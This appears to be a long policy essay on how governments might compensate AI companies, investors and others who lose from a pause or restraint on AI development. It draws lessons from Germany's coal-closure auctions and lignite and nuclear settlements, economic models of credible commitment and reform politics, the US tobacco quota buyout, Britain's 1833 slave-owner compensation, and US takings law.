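As of 2024, Germany was the only country that had used reverse auctions to close coal plants, according to Srivastav and Zaehringer. Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, describe the rules. Under a law of July 2020, owners of hard-coal plants and small lignite plants submitted sealed bids in euros per megawatt (MW) of capacity. Winners received exactly what they had bid, up to a legal ceiling that fell over time. They had to stop burning coal but could convert the plant to gas or biomass. From the fifth round on, if there were too few bids, the regulator could make up the gap by closing the oldest remaining plants without paying their owners. (The government negotiated its payments for large lignite plants instead, because two companies owned most of them.)

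The lowest price didn't necessarily win, because the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, divided each bid by the plant's past yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt and favored the lowest result (*Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity*, 2020). If two plants each bid €60,000 per MW, and one had emitted 4,000 tons per MW a year and the other 2,000, the heavier emitter would win with a score of €15 per ton against €30.

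The seven rounds went as follows:

| Round | Sought (MW) | Accepted (MW) | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047–150,000 |
| 2 (2021) | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0–59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0–155,000 |
| 4 (2021) | 433 | 532 | 116,000 | 75,000–116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | 1,222 | about 1,015 | 107,000 | up to 107,000 |
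| 6 (2022) | 698 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 7 (2023) | 542 | 280 | 89,000 | about 45,000–85,000 |

The fifth-round capacity is the six-round total of 10,454 MW, from Frontier Economics' *How (Not) to Auction the Phase-Out of Coal* (2023), minus the other five rounds' capacities.

At first, competition kept bids low. The average winning bid in the first round was €66,259 per MW, about 40% of the ceiling, and the round cost about €317 million. In the second round, even the highest winning bid was €59,000 per MW, which the regulator attributed to competition in *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Scott and colleagues think the owners didn't expect a third round and bid low to make sure of a place.

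A third round did take place, and it was unexpectedly large. According to the regulator's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021), plant owners offered less capacity than the regulator wanted, so all eleven bids won. The average rose to about €102,800, and the highest winning bid was at the ceiling. The same was true of the highest winning bid in each of the next three rounds. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany chooses three more coal plants to go offline by 2023* reports that the small fourth round was oversubscribed. By the sixth, only one eligible bid remained, according to TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022). Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant* reports that this bid came from the Zolling plant, whose owner received the maximum. With no competing bids, the auction had little advantage over a fixed price set by the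 government.

Frontier Economics blames the energy crisis for the later shortages of bids. Electricity prices soared in 2022, so owners stood to lose much more by closing, but parliament had set the ceilings on payments in a 2020 law. The government also let plants that had already won payments return to the market temporarily, and by January 2023 owners had announced the return of 12 units with 40% of all the capacity bought. The crisis can't explain the shortage in the third round, which came earlier. Many plants also sold heat, and their owners could take a guaranteed bonus for switching to another fuel instead of bidding in an auction they might lose, which may partly explain that shortage. Clean Energy Wire's *Low turnout in Germany's final auction for early coal power plant shutdowns* reports that owners offered barely half the capacity that the regulator wanted in the last round.

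An AI company's prospects can change faster than a coal plant's, so a ceiling fixed in law could go out of date within months. Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest letting plant owners name different prices for different closing dates. AI companies could likewise bid separately for pauses of six months, one year or two years, which would be useful when nobody knows how long the pause will need to last.

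### Did Germany pay for closures that would have happened anyway?

The European Commission approved the scheme in November 2020 because it expected competition to keep payments to the minimum needed, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid*. Less than two weeks later, the energy think tank Ember disagreed in *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020). It estimated that the seven largest first-round winners had together lost more than €200 million in two years. These plants had run at only 12% of capacity in the first ten months of 2020. Ember argued that the oldest plants would have closed before 2030 without a payment.

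Ember's estimates leave out income from heat and from electricity sold in advance, so the true losses may have been smaller. A plant that is losing money can also be worth keeping if prices might recover, and within two years they had recovered sharply. Ember's case is stronger for the oldest plants, which had little time left to benefit from a recovery.

The timing suggests the same thing. Winners of the first round had to stop selling coal power about a month after the result, and Srivastav and Zaehringer note the concern that such short notice attracted owners who were already planning to close. The prospect of payment may also have kept some plants open. Scott and colleagues estimate that keeping a coal plant open has a fixed cost of €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year, less than the average payment in the first round. An owner who expected to win could therefore run an unprofitable plant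 for another year and still gain overall. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have done this, though it was risky.

The payments were also a poor guide to what each owner lost. The energy company RWE collected €216 million of the €317 million, or almost €140,000 per MW by Ember's estimate, while the other winners averaged about €32,000. RWE's Ibbenbüren plant only just won, whereas Scott and colleagues calculate that Vattenfall, the Swedish state's power company, could have asked for significantly more for its Moorburg plant and still won. Some of the gap may reflect differences in cost, but when winners receive their own bids, owners who are better at guessing how much they can ask for also earn more.

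Moorburg was only five years old. Modern plants ran for more hours than old ones, so they emitted more per megawatt of capacity and ranked higher, even though they emitted less per unit of electricity. Some of the cleanest coal plants in Germany therefore closed first, and older ones ran more to replace them. Frontier Economics notes that this pattern didn't continue in later rounds. A government buying cuts in AI development could make a similar mistake if it paid companies to switch off chips instead of paying them to cut work on more capable models. A company could switch off the chips that serve its customers and keep using the rest for development.

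Still, Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) reports that the economists Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen found that the first five rounds cost about €700 million for 10,000 MW, and concluded that this was cheaper than negotiating with each company. Germany probably paid for some closures that would have happened anyway. It also had dozens of plants to choose from, whereas AI has far fewer leading companies, and Srivastav and Zaehringer think that auctions won't work where ownership is concentrated.

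Having few bidders creates another difficulty. When some coal plants close, electricity becomes scarcer and the remaining plants earn more, so an owner may prefer to wait. An AI company that stopped would lose customers to those that carried on. Its loss would then depend on who else stopped, so it couldn't work out an honest bid without guessing the auction's result.

Frontier Economics would have preferred tradable allowances. The government would cap the total amount of coal that plants may burn, give out allowances in proportion to past emissions and let owners trade them. An owner who can cut back cheaply would sell allowances to one who can't, and the sale would compensate the seller without officials having to know either company's costs. The same could work for a cap on computing power used in training, at least if there were enough companies for fair trading. The weakness is that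 allowances depend on past use, so companies that see the scheme coming have a reason to use more computing power now to get more allowances later.

### Overinvestment in expectation of payment

Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro analyzed this kind of problem in *The Taking of Land* (1984). A landowner who expects full market value if the state takes the land will build as though the state will never take it. If the state does take it, the building is wasted, but the owner doesn't bear the loss and so has no reason to avoid it.

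Suppose a data center costs 100 to build. It will earn 120 if there is no restraint on AI and nothing if there is one, and the chance of a restraint is 30%. The expected earnings are 0.7 × 120 = 84, which is less than the construction cost, so nobody should build it. But if the government has promised to replace lost earnings, the company receives 120 either way and builds. It would also build if the government promised to refund only the construction cost, since its expected receipts would be 84 + 0.3 × 100 = 114.

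A fixed payment avoids this. If the company will receive 50 under a restraint whether or not it builds, the payment doesn't affect its decision, and it won't build. But a payment that doesn't depend on what people have built may be much more or less than they lose. Any such scheme involves this trade-off, because the more closely compensation follows the actual loss, the less reason anyone has to keep the loss small.

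Paying losers nothing would give investors the right incentive, but it may give the government a bad one. If officials don't have to pay for a restraint, they may impose one that costs more than it is worth.

A cap on payments is a compromise. In the data center example, a cap below about 53 would stop the company from building, because 84 + 0.3 × 53 is just under 100, but a higher cap would not. The right level depends on the chance of a restraint, which investors and officials may judge very differently.

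Paying only for what companies owned before talks on a restraint began is simpler, since anyone who invests after that date bears the full risk. A German law passed in July 2020 applies a similar rule in its list of which plants the regulator closes first without payment. Owners who had spent enough on modernizing a plant could have up to three years taken off its official age, but only for money spent between 2010 and 2019, so nobody could move a plant down the list by spending more after the law passed.

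But no cut-off date can undo what companies built earlier in the hope of being paid.

Srivastav and Zaehringer are less worried about overinvestment in coal. They argue that the owner of a new plant would need a relatively high payment and so would probably lose the auction, and that Germany bans new coal plants anyway. The ban is a good answer, but the argument about auctions is weaker. According to Ember, half the capacity that won in the first round was less than six years old. The money to build a plant has already been spent, so the owner's bid depends on how much the plant can still earn. The owner of a new data center with poor prospects might likewise be glad to accept a fairly low payment.

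A cut-off date also doesn't stop an owner from keeping a failing project alive to collect the payment, because the project already existed on that date. Some German plant owners may have done this. A ceiling on payments below the cost of keeping the project going for another year would remove much of the temptation. But it would also be too low for owners whose plants or projects still had a future, who have the most to lose by stopping.

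## Making the promise of compensation believable

Once a government and an AI company have agreed on a price for slowing down, each has to trust the other to keep to the deal. The government may stop paying once the company has slowed down, because by then the company's engineers will have taken other jobs and no one will worry about its threats to resume. The company may take the money and resume anyway, or threaten to resume unless the government pays more. Neither side's promise is, on its own, a credible commitment, meaning a promise that its maker will still have reason, or be forced, to keep when the time comes.

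Suppose a restraint is worth 16 a year to the government and costs the company 10 a year, and they agree on two years at 12 a year. If the government pays all 24 on the first day, it cannot cheat the company later. But the company can resume the restrained work in the second year, and the government will have paid 24 for one year of restraint worth 16. If the government instead pays 12 at the end of each year, it can withhold the second payment from a company that has resumed the work, but also from one that has kept its word.

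| Payment | What happens in the second year | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | Both keep their word | +4 | +8 |
| All up front | The company resumes | +14 | −8 |
| End of each year | The company resumes | +2 | +4 |
| End of each year | The government doesn't pay | −8 | +20 |

A longer deal gives the government some reason to keep its promise. If it withholds a payment, it saves 12 but gives up a gain of 4 a year, so it is better off paying if it expects the deal to run for more than three further years. With quarterly payments of 3, it would give up a gain of 1 a quarter, and the threshold would fall to three further quarters.

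This reasoning assumes that an unpaid company can resume work where it left off. If many of its staff have left during a year's pause, resuming might recover only 4 of the 10 it loses each year. The government could then offer 5 for the second year, and the company would accept, receiving 17 in total for losses of 20. If the restraint is a law, the company can't resume at all, so it has to rely on courts or politics to get paid.

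### When votes protect the losers

Losers with enough votes can secure their own compensation. Jain and Mukand (2003), in *Redistributive Promises and the Adoption of Economic Reform*, studied what happens if voters decide on compensation only after a reform has taken effect. According to *Political Economy of Reform* (2008), a blogger's survey of this literature, a reform that raises total welfare can then pass even if people don't know whether they will gain or lose, but a reform that benefits a majority still can't.

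In the earlier example based on Fernandez and Rodrik, 59 of 100 voters gain from a restraint, but 51 of the 100 can't tell in advance whether they will be among them. Once the restraint is in force, the 59 winners have a majority and can vote down any compensation. The 51 uncertain voters expect this, so they reject the restraint.

Now suppose that 41 voters will gain 3 each and 59 will lose 1 each. Thirty already know that they will gain. The other 70 include 11 winners and all 59 losers, so each of them expects a payoff of (33 − 59)/70, or about −0.37. Without compensation, they would vote no. But this time the losers will have the majority afterward. A tax of 1.5 on each winner would raise 61.5, enough to cover all 59 losses, and the losers will vote for it. The 70 know this, so they can safely support the restraint.

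A restraint on AI that most people welcomed would resemble the first example. Its losers would be a minority, and the more popular the restraint was, the less they could rely on voting to win compensation.

Tightening a restraint in stages may add to the problem. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) models a two-stage reform in which workers gradually learn whether they gain. A successful first stage creates many winners. The remaining workers then fear that a second success would put the winners in control and end their compensation, so they may vote against continuing the reform even if it would raise total income. The problem can be worse in a state that is good at taxing and paying people, because workers lose more when they lose control of such a state. Jain and colleagues had developing countries in mind, including Peru and Argentina in the 1990s, where opposition grew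 after reforms had begun to work. But a government that planned to lower a cap on AI training every year or two might face a similar problem.

### Losing the power to collect

In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway track and the Russian Empire had 501. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rulers may block a technology that could enrich their country, rather than let it in and tax the proceeds, because they might lose power and then be unable to collect the tax.

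In the model, a monopolist controls the government and can block a rival's better technology at a cost C. The monopolist blocks it if

(q − s)T + P − sR > C

where q is the chance of staying in power after blocking and s is the chance after letting the technology in. T is what the monopolist collects from citizens while in power, P is the profit from the old technology, and R is the most that a tax on the rival could raise.

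Suppose T = 10, P = 5, R = 8 and C = 1. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power whether or not it blocks the technology, then q = s = 1, the left side is 5 − 8 = −3, and the monopolist allows the technology. If the technology is just as productive but blocking it gives a 90% chance of staying in power and allowing it gives 40%, the left side is 5 + 5 − 3.2 = 6.8, and the monopolist blocks it.

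Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to the landowners of nineteenth-century Europe, who generally stood to lose from industrialization. In Britain and Germany, the landowners expected to keep their political power and did not resist. The German landowners used that power to win tariffs on imported crops, which amounted to compensation. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, the elites feared for their power and held industry back. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their explanation of why these countries differed is speculative.

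The losers in this theory block a technology, whereas the losers from slowing AI would block a restraint on one. The logic can still apply, because it depends on who holds power after the change. It fits AI companies only partly, since they can't levy taxes and their influence comes from money, expertise and widely used products. A company that kept selling its existing models during a short pause would keep most of that influence and could fight for its payments. Under a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, a company that had staked everything on superintelligence might soon have too little influence to do so. It would have reason to oppose the ban even if the promised payment exceeded its loss.

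States fit the theory better because no court can reliably force a foreign government to pay, and a country that expects AI to decide military power would be giving up some of its means of enforcing the deal, though a nuclear power would still have others. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) adds that threats from abroad may make elites less inclined to block change. Russia's rulers, for example, dropped their opposition to industry after losing the Crimean War. The same pressure works against a deal to restrain AI, because fear of a rival is a reason to build faster.

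Workers can lose their leverage too. Gazmararian and Tingley (2022), in *Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up*, point out that coal miners have a union and a place in an important industry, and that they lose both if they scatter to new jobs. President Reagan had already cut the aid for trade-displaced workers that American unions had won from the Kennedy administration.

### Do people believe these promises?

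Gazmararian and Tingley's later book, *Uncertain Futures* (2023), examines whether Americans trust the government to help places that depend on fossil fuels. Its chapter *Asking People, Communities, and Companies* reports an August 2022 survey of 3,018 people. Respondents imagined that the federal government had promised a ten-year investment in their area, and said whether they thought it would reduce, keep or expand the investment. Only 29% were certain that the investment would continue. The other 71% includes people who were merely unsure, so the share who outright disbelieved the promise was smaller. But local officials, and people at county fairs in a coal and gas region around southwest Pennsylvania, were more convinced than the general public that the government would cut back.

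Another survey asked 2,015 people whether the federal government would keep a promise to send states and towns resources for dealing with climate change, and 17% thought it would. People's answers were more closely related to their trust in government than to their party. In a third survey, 11% of the public thought the federal government had always kept its economic promises to their area, and 38% thought it rarely had. A Republican official in rural Illinois told the researchers that "local folks don't count on anything until it's in hand."

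The experiments in the 2022 paper used a national sample of about 1,100 people to test what would make them more trusting. In one, people chose between pairs of programs offering tax credits to create renewable-energy jobs in struggling counties. The programs varied at random in size, length, level of support from the two parties, who could reverse them, and whether they came with guaranteed money for schools. People preferred programs that nobody could reverse, and they disliked those that a president or governor could cancel more than those that took a vote of lawmakers to cancel. Weak support from one of the parties put people off the most, even more than a smaller or shorter credit. The school money, meant to show that the government was serious, made no difference overall.

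Another experiment was closer to a restraint on AI. Gazmararian and Tingley asked people to imagine that a federal pollution rule would cause layoffs at the main employer where they worked, and that the government would pay for retraining and local development. They varied whether a future Congress could reverse the aid and whether both parties backed it. Overall, 69% said they would support the rule, though only 51% of Republicans did. Support rose when the aid was irreversible or bipartisan, but 60% of the whole sample expected the government to cut the aid.

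The third experiment gave the government a financial reason to keep its word. Workers would borrow money from their state to retrain for wind and solar jobs. In one version they had to repay the loan regardless, while in the other they owed nothing if there weren't enough such jobs after five years, so the state would lose money by abandoning the industry. People were more willing to enroll when the loan was forgivable. When forgivable loans made up 5% of the state budget instead of 1%, people's estimate of the share of trainees who would find such jobs rose by 5.1 percentage points.

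These people were answering for an imagined town, and some were judging an offer that could not be made in reality, since a later Congress can repeal almost any aid program. The ranking of the options is probably more reliable than the levels of support. The Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Fossil Fuel communities support climate policy coupled with just transition assistance* describes another experiment, with 248 people in Appalachia and a national sample, which found that fossil-fuel communities support climate policy if it comes with aid. Real workers can be harder to satisfy. *Agencies of transition* (Kleinheisterkamp-González, 2025) examines why German coal workers do not accept the end of coal despite strong unions and negotiated benefits.

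For AI, the finding about the two parties may matter most. President Obama announced limits on power-plant emissions by executive action in 2015, and President Trump began to scrap them two years later. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with its large green investments, in 2022, but no Republican senator voted for it. A month later, about half the public expected Republicans to try to reverse it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress did end many of its clean-energy tax credits early. Hopkins and Sigler (2024) chose a fair question as the title of their review of the book, *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?* If one party passed a restraint on AI over the other's objections, its opponents might later repeal both the restraint and the payments. Investors could accept that, but they would be much worse off if Congress kept the restraint and cut the payments to save money.

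### Tying the government's hands

Paying up front is the simplest way to protect the losers. *Executive action that lasts*, a study of American presidents, argues that policies are usually harder to undo if carrying them out means releasing or moving government assets. A check that an engineer has already cashed is one example. The drawback, as in the two-year example, is that the recipient may resume the work. But if the recipient is a domestic company, the government can make the restraint a law and enforce it. The company then needs protection more than the government does, which is an argument for paying early.

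Escrow gives both sides some protection. The government deposits the money with a neutral third party, who releases it as the company complies. In the example, the government would deposit 24 at the start, and the company would receive 12 after each year of verified restraint. If the company resumed work in the second year, it would gain 2 overall instead of 4, and the government would get the other 12 back. But this works only while resuming is worth less than the payment. If a discovery raised the value of a year's work from 10 to 14, the company would either resume and give up that year's 12 or demand more, and the government might well agree to pay up to 16. Escrow also requires someone who can tell whether the company has stopped.

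A legal entitlement gives the loser a right to payment that a court can enforce, but the legislature that wrote the entitlement can usually rewrite it. Ordinary government bonds would be harder to escape. If investors received the same bonds that pension funds and foreign central banks hold, the government couldn't stop paying them without defaulting on the other bondholders too. The retraining loans similarly made it expensive for a later government to change the policy.

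People who distrust the government may prefer someone else to handle the money. For *Varieties of just transition*, Mohlakoana, Lokhat and colleagues (2023) interviewed 51 coal miners, power-plant workers and other residents in Mpumalanga, a South African coal province. Most preferred quick cash payments to individuals over retraining or new infrastructure. They didn't want the government or the unions to run the fund, and preferred independent bodies such as charities or the judiciary. Fifty-one interviews can't measure opinion across the province, but they suggest that the choice of trustee can matter to the people waiting for the money. If the government has to refill the fund every year, though, it can still underfund it, whoever the trustee is.

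### Renting restraint by the year

A yearly payment conditional on continued restraint works like rent. In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016), the economist Bård Harstad analyzes such deals for tropical forests. He considers an owner who is tempted to cut down a forest and a buyer who values it more standing. The owner would leave the trees alone if a sale were likely, but then the buyer would get the benefit for free and have no reason to pay. So the owner has to keep cutting some of the time, or at least be likely to cut, to give the buyer a reason to pay.

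In Harstad's model, conservation is less likely when it is more valuable, and cutting increases when several buyers are interested. If the owner sets the price and both sides are patient, the forest is certain to disappear. A rental market has similar problems. According to Harstad, renting is better than buying if the owner would gain a lot by cutting, conservation is worth fairly little to the buyer, and protecting a distant forest is expensive. That could explain why countries buy land for conservation at home but rent conservation abroad.

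AI companies and governments could easily fall into the same trap. A company that holds back a dangerous model out of caution gives others no reason to pay it, but a company that announces a bigger training run may get an offer. If several governments would benefit from the restraint, each may wait for another to pay. The comparison also suggests buying out companies at home, where the government can enforce the purchase, and paying other countries annually. Foreign governments would then have to believe the money will keep coming, and rich countries have broken such pledges before.

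Another weakness of rent is that if a company stops complying and trains a much more capable model, the payer can withhold the next check, but the model will still exist. An owner paid to preserve a forest can also destroy it for good, but cutting it down usually takes time, so the payer can stop paying after the first few acres. With AI, the damage could come in one step. Monthly payments would limit the payer's financial loss but not this danger, so the payer would have to monitor the company's training runs closely enough to notice a violation before it was complete.

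### Promising that the slowdown will end

People who lose from a slowdown also need to know when it will end, which may matter more to a patient than any payment.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies whether a government can promise both safety and a limit on delay. The government would cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at close to 1% and let no stage of AI development arrive more than twelve months later than it would at full speed. Gan intends the deadline to stop a rival country from catching up, but investors and patients would also know the longest delay they could face.

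Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces risk, so Gan takes the numbers from AI Futures' judgments. Without extra protection, the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to this research, it would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 in total. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, the research alone would take more than 34 months.

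If safety research is productive enough, a company could do it first and then develop its models at the original pace. This is possible because the company's computing power keeps growing. If that power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for research that would originally have taken half. Gan calculates that one version of this plan would carry an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, if research were just productive enough for the company to keep both promises. Customers would lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. Stronger evidence that safety research works would reduce the loss. At the productivity Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1% over five years.

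A government that can't be sure of keeping its promises on both the length of the delay and the level of risk has to choose which to keep. A cap on risk lets the delay grow if research goes badly, while a rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power keeps the dates but lets the risk grow. Investors who are told that a restraint will end "when it is safe" are being promised a cap on risk with no fixed end date, and they would be right to ask for more money.

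In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good." A temporary pause that becomes permanent would be an obvious example, since people would suffer the harms of waiting and never get the technology.

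A law can guard against this by expiring on a fixed date, so that supporters of the restraint must win another vote to continue it. Sanders' data center moratorium instead stays in force until Congress votes to end it. An expiry date isn't a guarantee, since Congress can renew the law repeatedly. Companies that gain from the restraint may also lobby to extend it. The company in the two-year example receives 2 a year more in payments than it loses, so it might lobby for a third year.

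The government could instead promise to pay more if the slowdown runs late, say 1 a month for the first twelve months and 2 a month after that. This would give officials a reason to finish on time and give the losers more money if the slowdown ran over. But a slowdown is most likely to run late when safety research has gone badly, so officials would face the most pressure to end it at the most dangerous time to do so.

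## Buying out companies and investors

### Germany's lignite plants

In August 2020 Germany's parliament set by law the compensation that two large producers of lignite, a soft brown coal that is one of the dirtiest fuels in use, would receive for giving it up. RWE would get €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. The government negotiated these sums directly, but used auctions to set compensation for most hard-coal plants. It had considered closing the plants without payment, but rejected this because it would interfere more with the owners' property rights.

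Payments like these need approval from the European Commission, which checks that governments don't give some companies an unfair advantage. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) lists the Commission's doubts about Germany's figures. Germany assumed that without the law the plants would run for another 48 to 70 years, although 13 of RWE's 16 units opened in the 1960s and 1970s. It also relied on price forecasts from 2018 and supplied data on only two individual units.

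Germany then submitted a new calculation for RWE that left out all profits after 2026 and covered only the nine units that had closed or were due to close by the end of March 2025. It used the prices at which traders were buying and selling future electricity and carbon permits, instead of long-range forecasts. The energy crisis had lifted the average German electricity price from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, so a few years of lost profit at eight of the units now came to €2.2 billion. Germany claimed nothing for the ninth. RWE's €2.6 billion would be paid in ten yearly instalments, so its present value was only €1.7 billion, less than the lost profit. Germany argued that this justified the payment, and the Commission approved it in December 2023.

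Germany's payment to RWE stayed at €2.6 billion even though the reason for it changed completely. In 2022, RWE also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money, though it could run two older ones for 15 more months at crisis prices. The payment therefore looks more like a negotiated price than a measure of RWE's losses. Germany was partly paying for a promise not to sue, which was included in the contract.

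Refunding only the investment that RWE had yet to recover would have been far cheaper. RWE would have fully written off 14 of the 16 units by their closing dates, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030. The campaign group ClientEarth told the Commission that the German constitution protects neither investments that have already paid for themselves nor profits that depend on the law staying favorable. RWE replied that the constitution protects its right to run the plants and profit from them, and that €2.6 billion was less than the damage. Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* describes a middle position, in which constitutional compensation is based on fairness and can exceed the unrecovered investment, but isn't calculated from lost profits.

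The same choice would arise with AI companies. Most of their data centers are only a few years old, so their unrecovered investment would be large, but an auditor could check the amount.

LEAG's deal handles uncertainty better. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the government first covers the fixed costs of closing early, such as income support for workers and extra work on the old mines. It will calculate lost profits by formula only when each plant closes, so nobody has to forecast them into the late 2030s. The total can't exceed €1.75 billion. The formula works because electricity and carbon permits have market prices, whereas no market sets a price for the profits of an AI model that nobody has trained.

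In August 2026 the German government delayed a report on whether the 2030 coal exit is safe for the electricity supply, which led traders to expect that it might keep 3.6 gigawatts of RWE's plants on standby until 2033 (The Express Tribune, *Germany may continue to run some coal plants*, 2026). RWE's chief executive said that the 2030 date had not changed. A government that paused AI development might likewise want to be able to restart it in case a rival country caught up. It would then have to pay companies to keep their research teams together, which is nearly the opposite of buying them out.

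### The nuclear settlement

Germany's payments to nuclear companies followed a policy reversal. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce before it had to close. In December 2010 parliament added about 12 years' worth of output per plant. The Fukushima disaster happened in Japan three months later, and in the summer of 2011 parliament canceled the extra output and set fixed closing dates, which the owners challenged in court.

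The companies won a partial victory five years later. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the closures were not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything for itself or anyone else. It also ruled that the government owed nothing for canceling the 12 extra years, because parliament had granted them as a matter of policy and not in return for anything, and the companies had barely had time to adapt to them. The court gave lawmakers wide leeway over a high-risk technology. They could respond to a disaster that changed public awareness of the risks, even if it revealed no new danger.

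But the government did owe something for two narrower losses. Two companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates, and those allowances had been compensation for the first phase-out. Owners had also invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011, after parliament encouraged them to expect the plants to run for longer.

The government took another four years to settle. A 2018 law offered up to €1 billion, but in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found that it had not fixed the violations. In 2021 the government kept the closing date and agreed to pay almost €2.5 billion: €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* gives the rate for lost output as €33.22 per megawatt-hour, with further money for wasted investments. The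 Independent reported that the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including one that Vattenfall had brought before an arbitration panel in Washington.

On this reasoning, an AI company would have a weak claim to the profits it hoped to make from superintelligence, but a much stronger claim to money it spent because the government invited it to. A government that encouraged data centers with tax breaks and fast permits, then halted them three months later, would be in roughly the same position as Germany after Fukushima.

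### Tobacco quotas

The American tobacco buyout of 2004 shows how much a payment can differ from the market value of what the owner gives up. Since the 1930s the federal government had limited the supply of tobacco with quotas, which gave their owners the right to sell a set number of pounds. Many owners had stopped farming and rented their quotas to growers. Congress abolished the system and promised $7 for each pound of quota owned and $3 for each pound grown, totaling $9.6 billion over ten years. About 437,000 quota owners and 57,000 growers qualified (Capehart 2005, *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*).

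Quota in Kentucky had sold for an average of $2.58 a pound in 2001. Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* explains how lawmakers arrived at much higher figures. Most of the bills offered owners $8, which is what $0.40 of yearly rent is worth if it continues forever and the interest rate is 5%, since 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. People who were actually buying quota didn't expect it to last forever. They were paying about what five years of rent was worth:

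0.62 × (1 − 1.05⁻⁵) / 0.05 ≈ $2.68

where $0.62 is the yearly rent in Kentucky at the time. The final $7 was about 2.7 times the market price. For quota owners who didn't farm, Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, put it at 16 years of rent for one main type of tobacco and 21 years for the other.

Buyers had discounted the quota because they thought the program might end, but Congress then paid as if it had been certain to continue. AI shares raise the same problem. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without a restraint and $40 with one, and investors put the chance of a restraint at 30%. The share trades at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = $82. If the restraint passes and the government pays $60 per share, someone who bought at $82 has $100, a profit of $18. A payment of $42 would leave that person even. The government would also have to choose carefully which day's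 share price to use, since the price would fall as the vote approached.

The tobacco payments came with almost no conditions. Recipients could keep growing tobacco, stop, or sell their future payments to a third party, according to NC State Extension's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2013). Many older growers retired on the money. NC State Extension's *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2013) reports that the number of tobacco farmers fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,234 in 2007, though part of the drop came from a change in who counted as a farmer. Those who stayed ran bigger farms and could now plant as much as they wanted.

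The tobacco buyout ended a limit on tobacco instead of creating one. Many health advocates had backed it on the understanding that the Food and Drug Administration would gain the power to regulate tobacco products. The Senate's version included that power, but the final law left it out, so quota owners got their money five years before Congress granted it. Supporters of paying AI companies for restraint would do well to put the payment and the restraint in the same law, and to make the first depend on the second.

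The buyout's funding was more promising. Cigarette makers and importers paid for the buyout according to their market shares, and Philip Morris supported it. Manufacturers had something to gain, since cheaper American leaf might have saved them around $270 million a year.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

Britain's £20 million for slave owners in 1833 was far larger relative to the size of the state that paid it. Commissioners worked out the average price of enslaved people in each colony from sales between 1822 and 1830, which put their total market value at about £45 million. The owners therefore received a little under half of that in cash. They also kept their former slaves as "apprentices," who had to work for them without pay for up to 45 hours a week. The government borrowed most of the money, and British taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015.

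Compensating the slave owners worked as a side payment. The bill passed the House of Lords, and about 800,000 people were free by 1838. But Parliament was paying the owners to stop doing something they should never have done. To value people at their sale price, it had to treat them as property in the same law that declared they were not. Some abolitionists said at the time that if anyone was owed compensation, it was the enslaved. The usual defense is that people would have stayed enslaved for longer if Parliament had waited for the Lords to give way without the payment. That is a reason to pay the owners as one might pay a ransom, but it doesn't show that they deserved the money.

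### When US law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, so it nearly always has to pay for what it seizes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that Sanders' plan to collect half of the big AI companies' stock would be a seizure even if Sanders calls it a tax. Somin accepts that the government may restrict dangerous uses of AI. A pause on training is such a restriction, and it is much harder for owners to win compensation for restrictions than for seizures.

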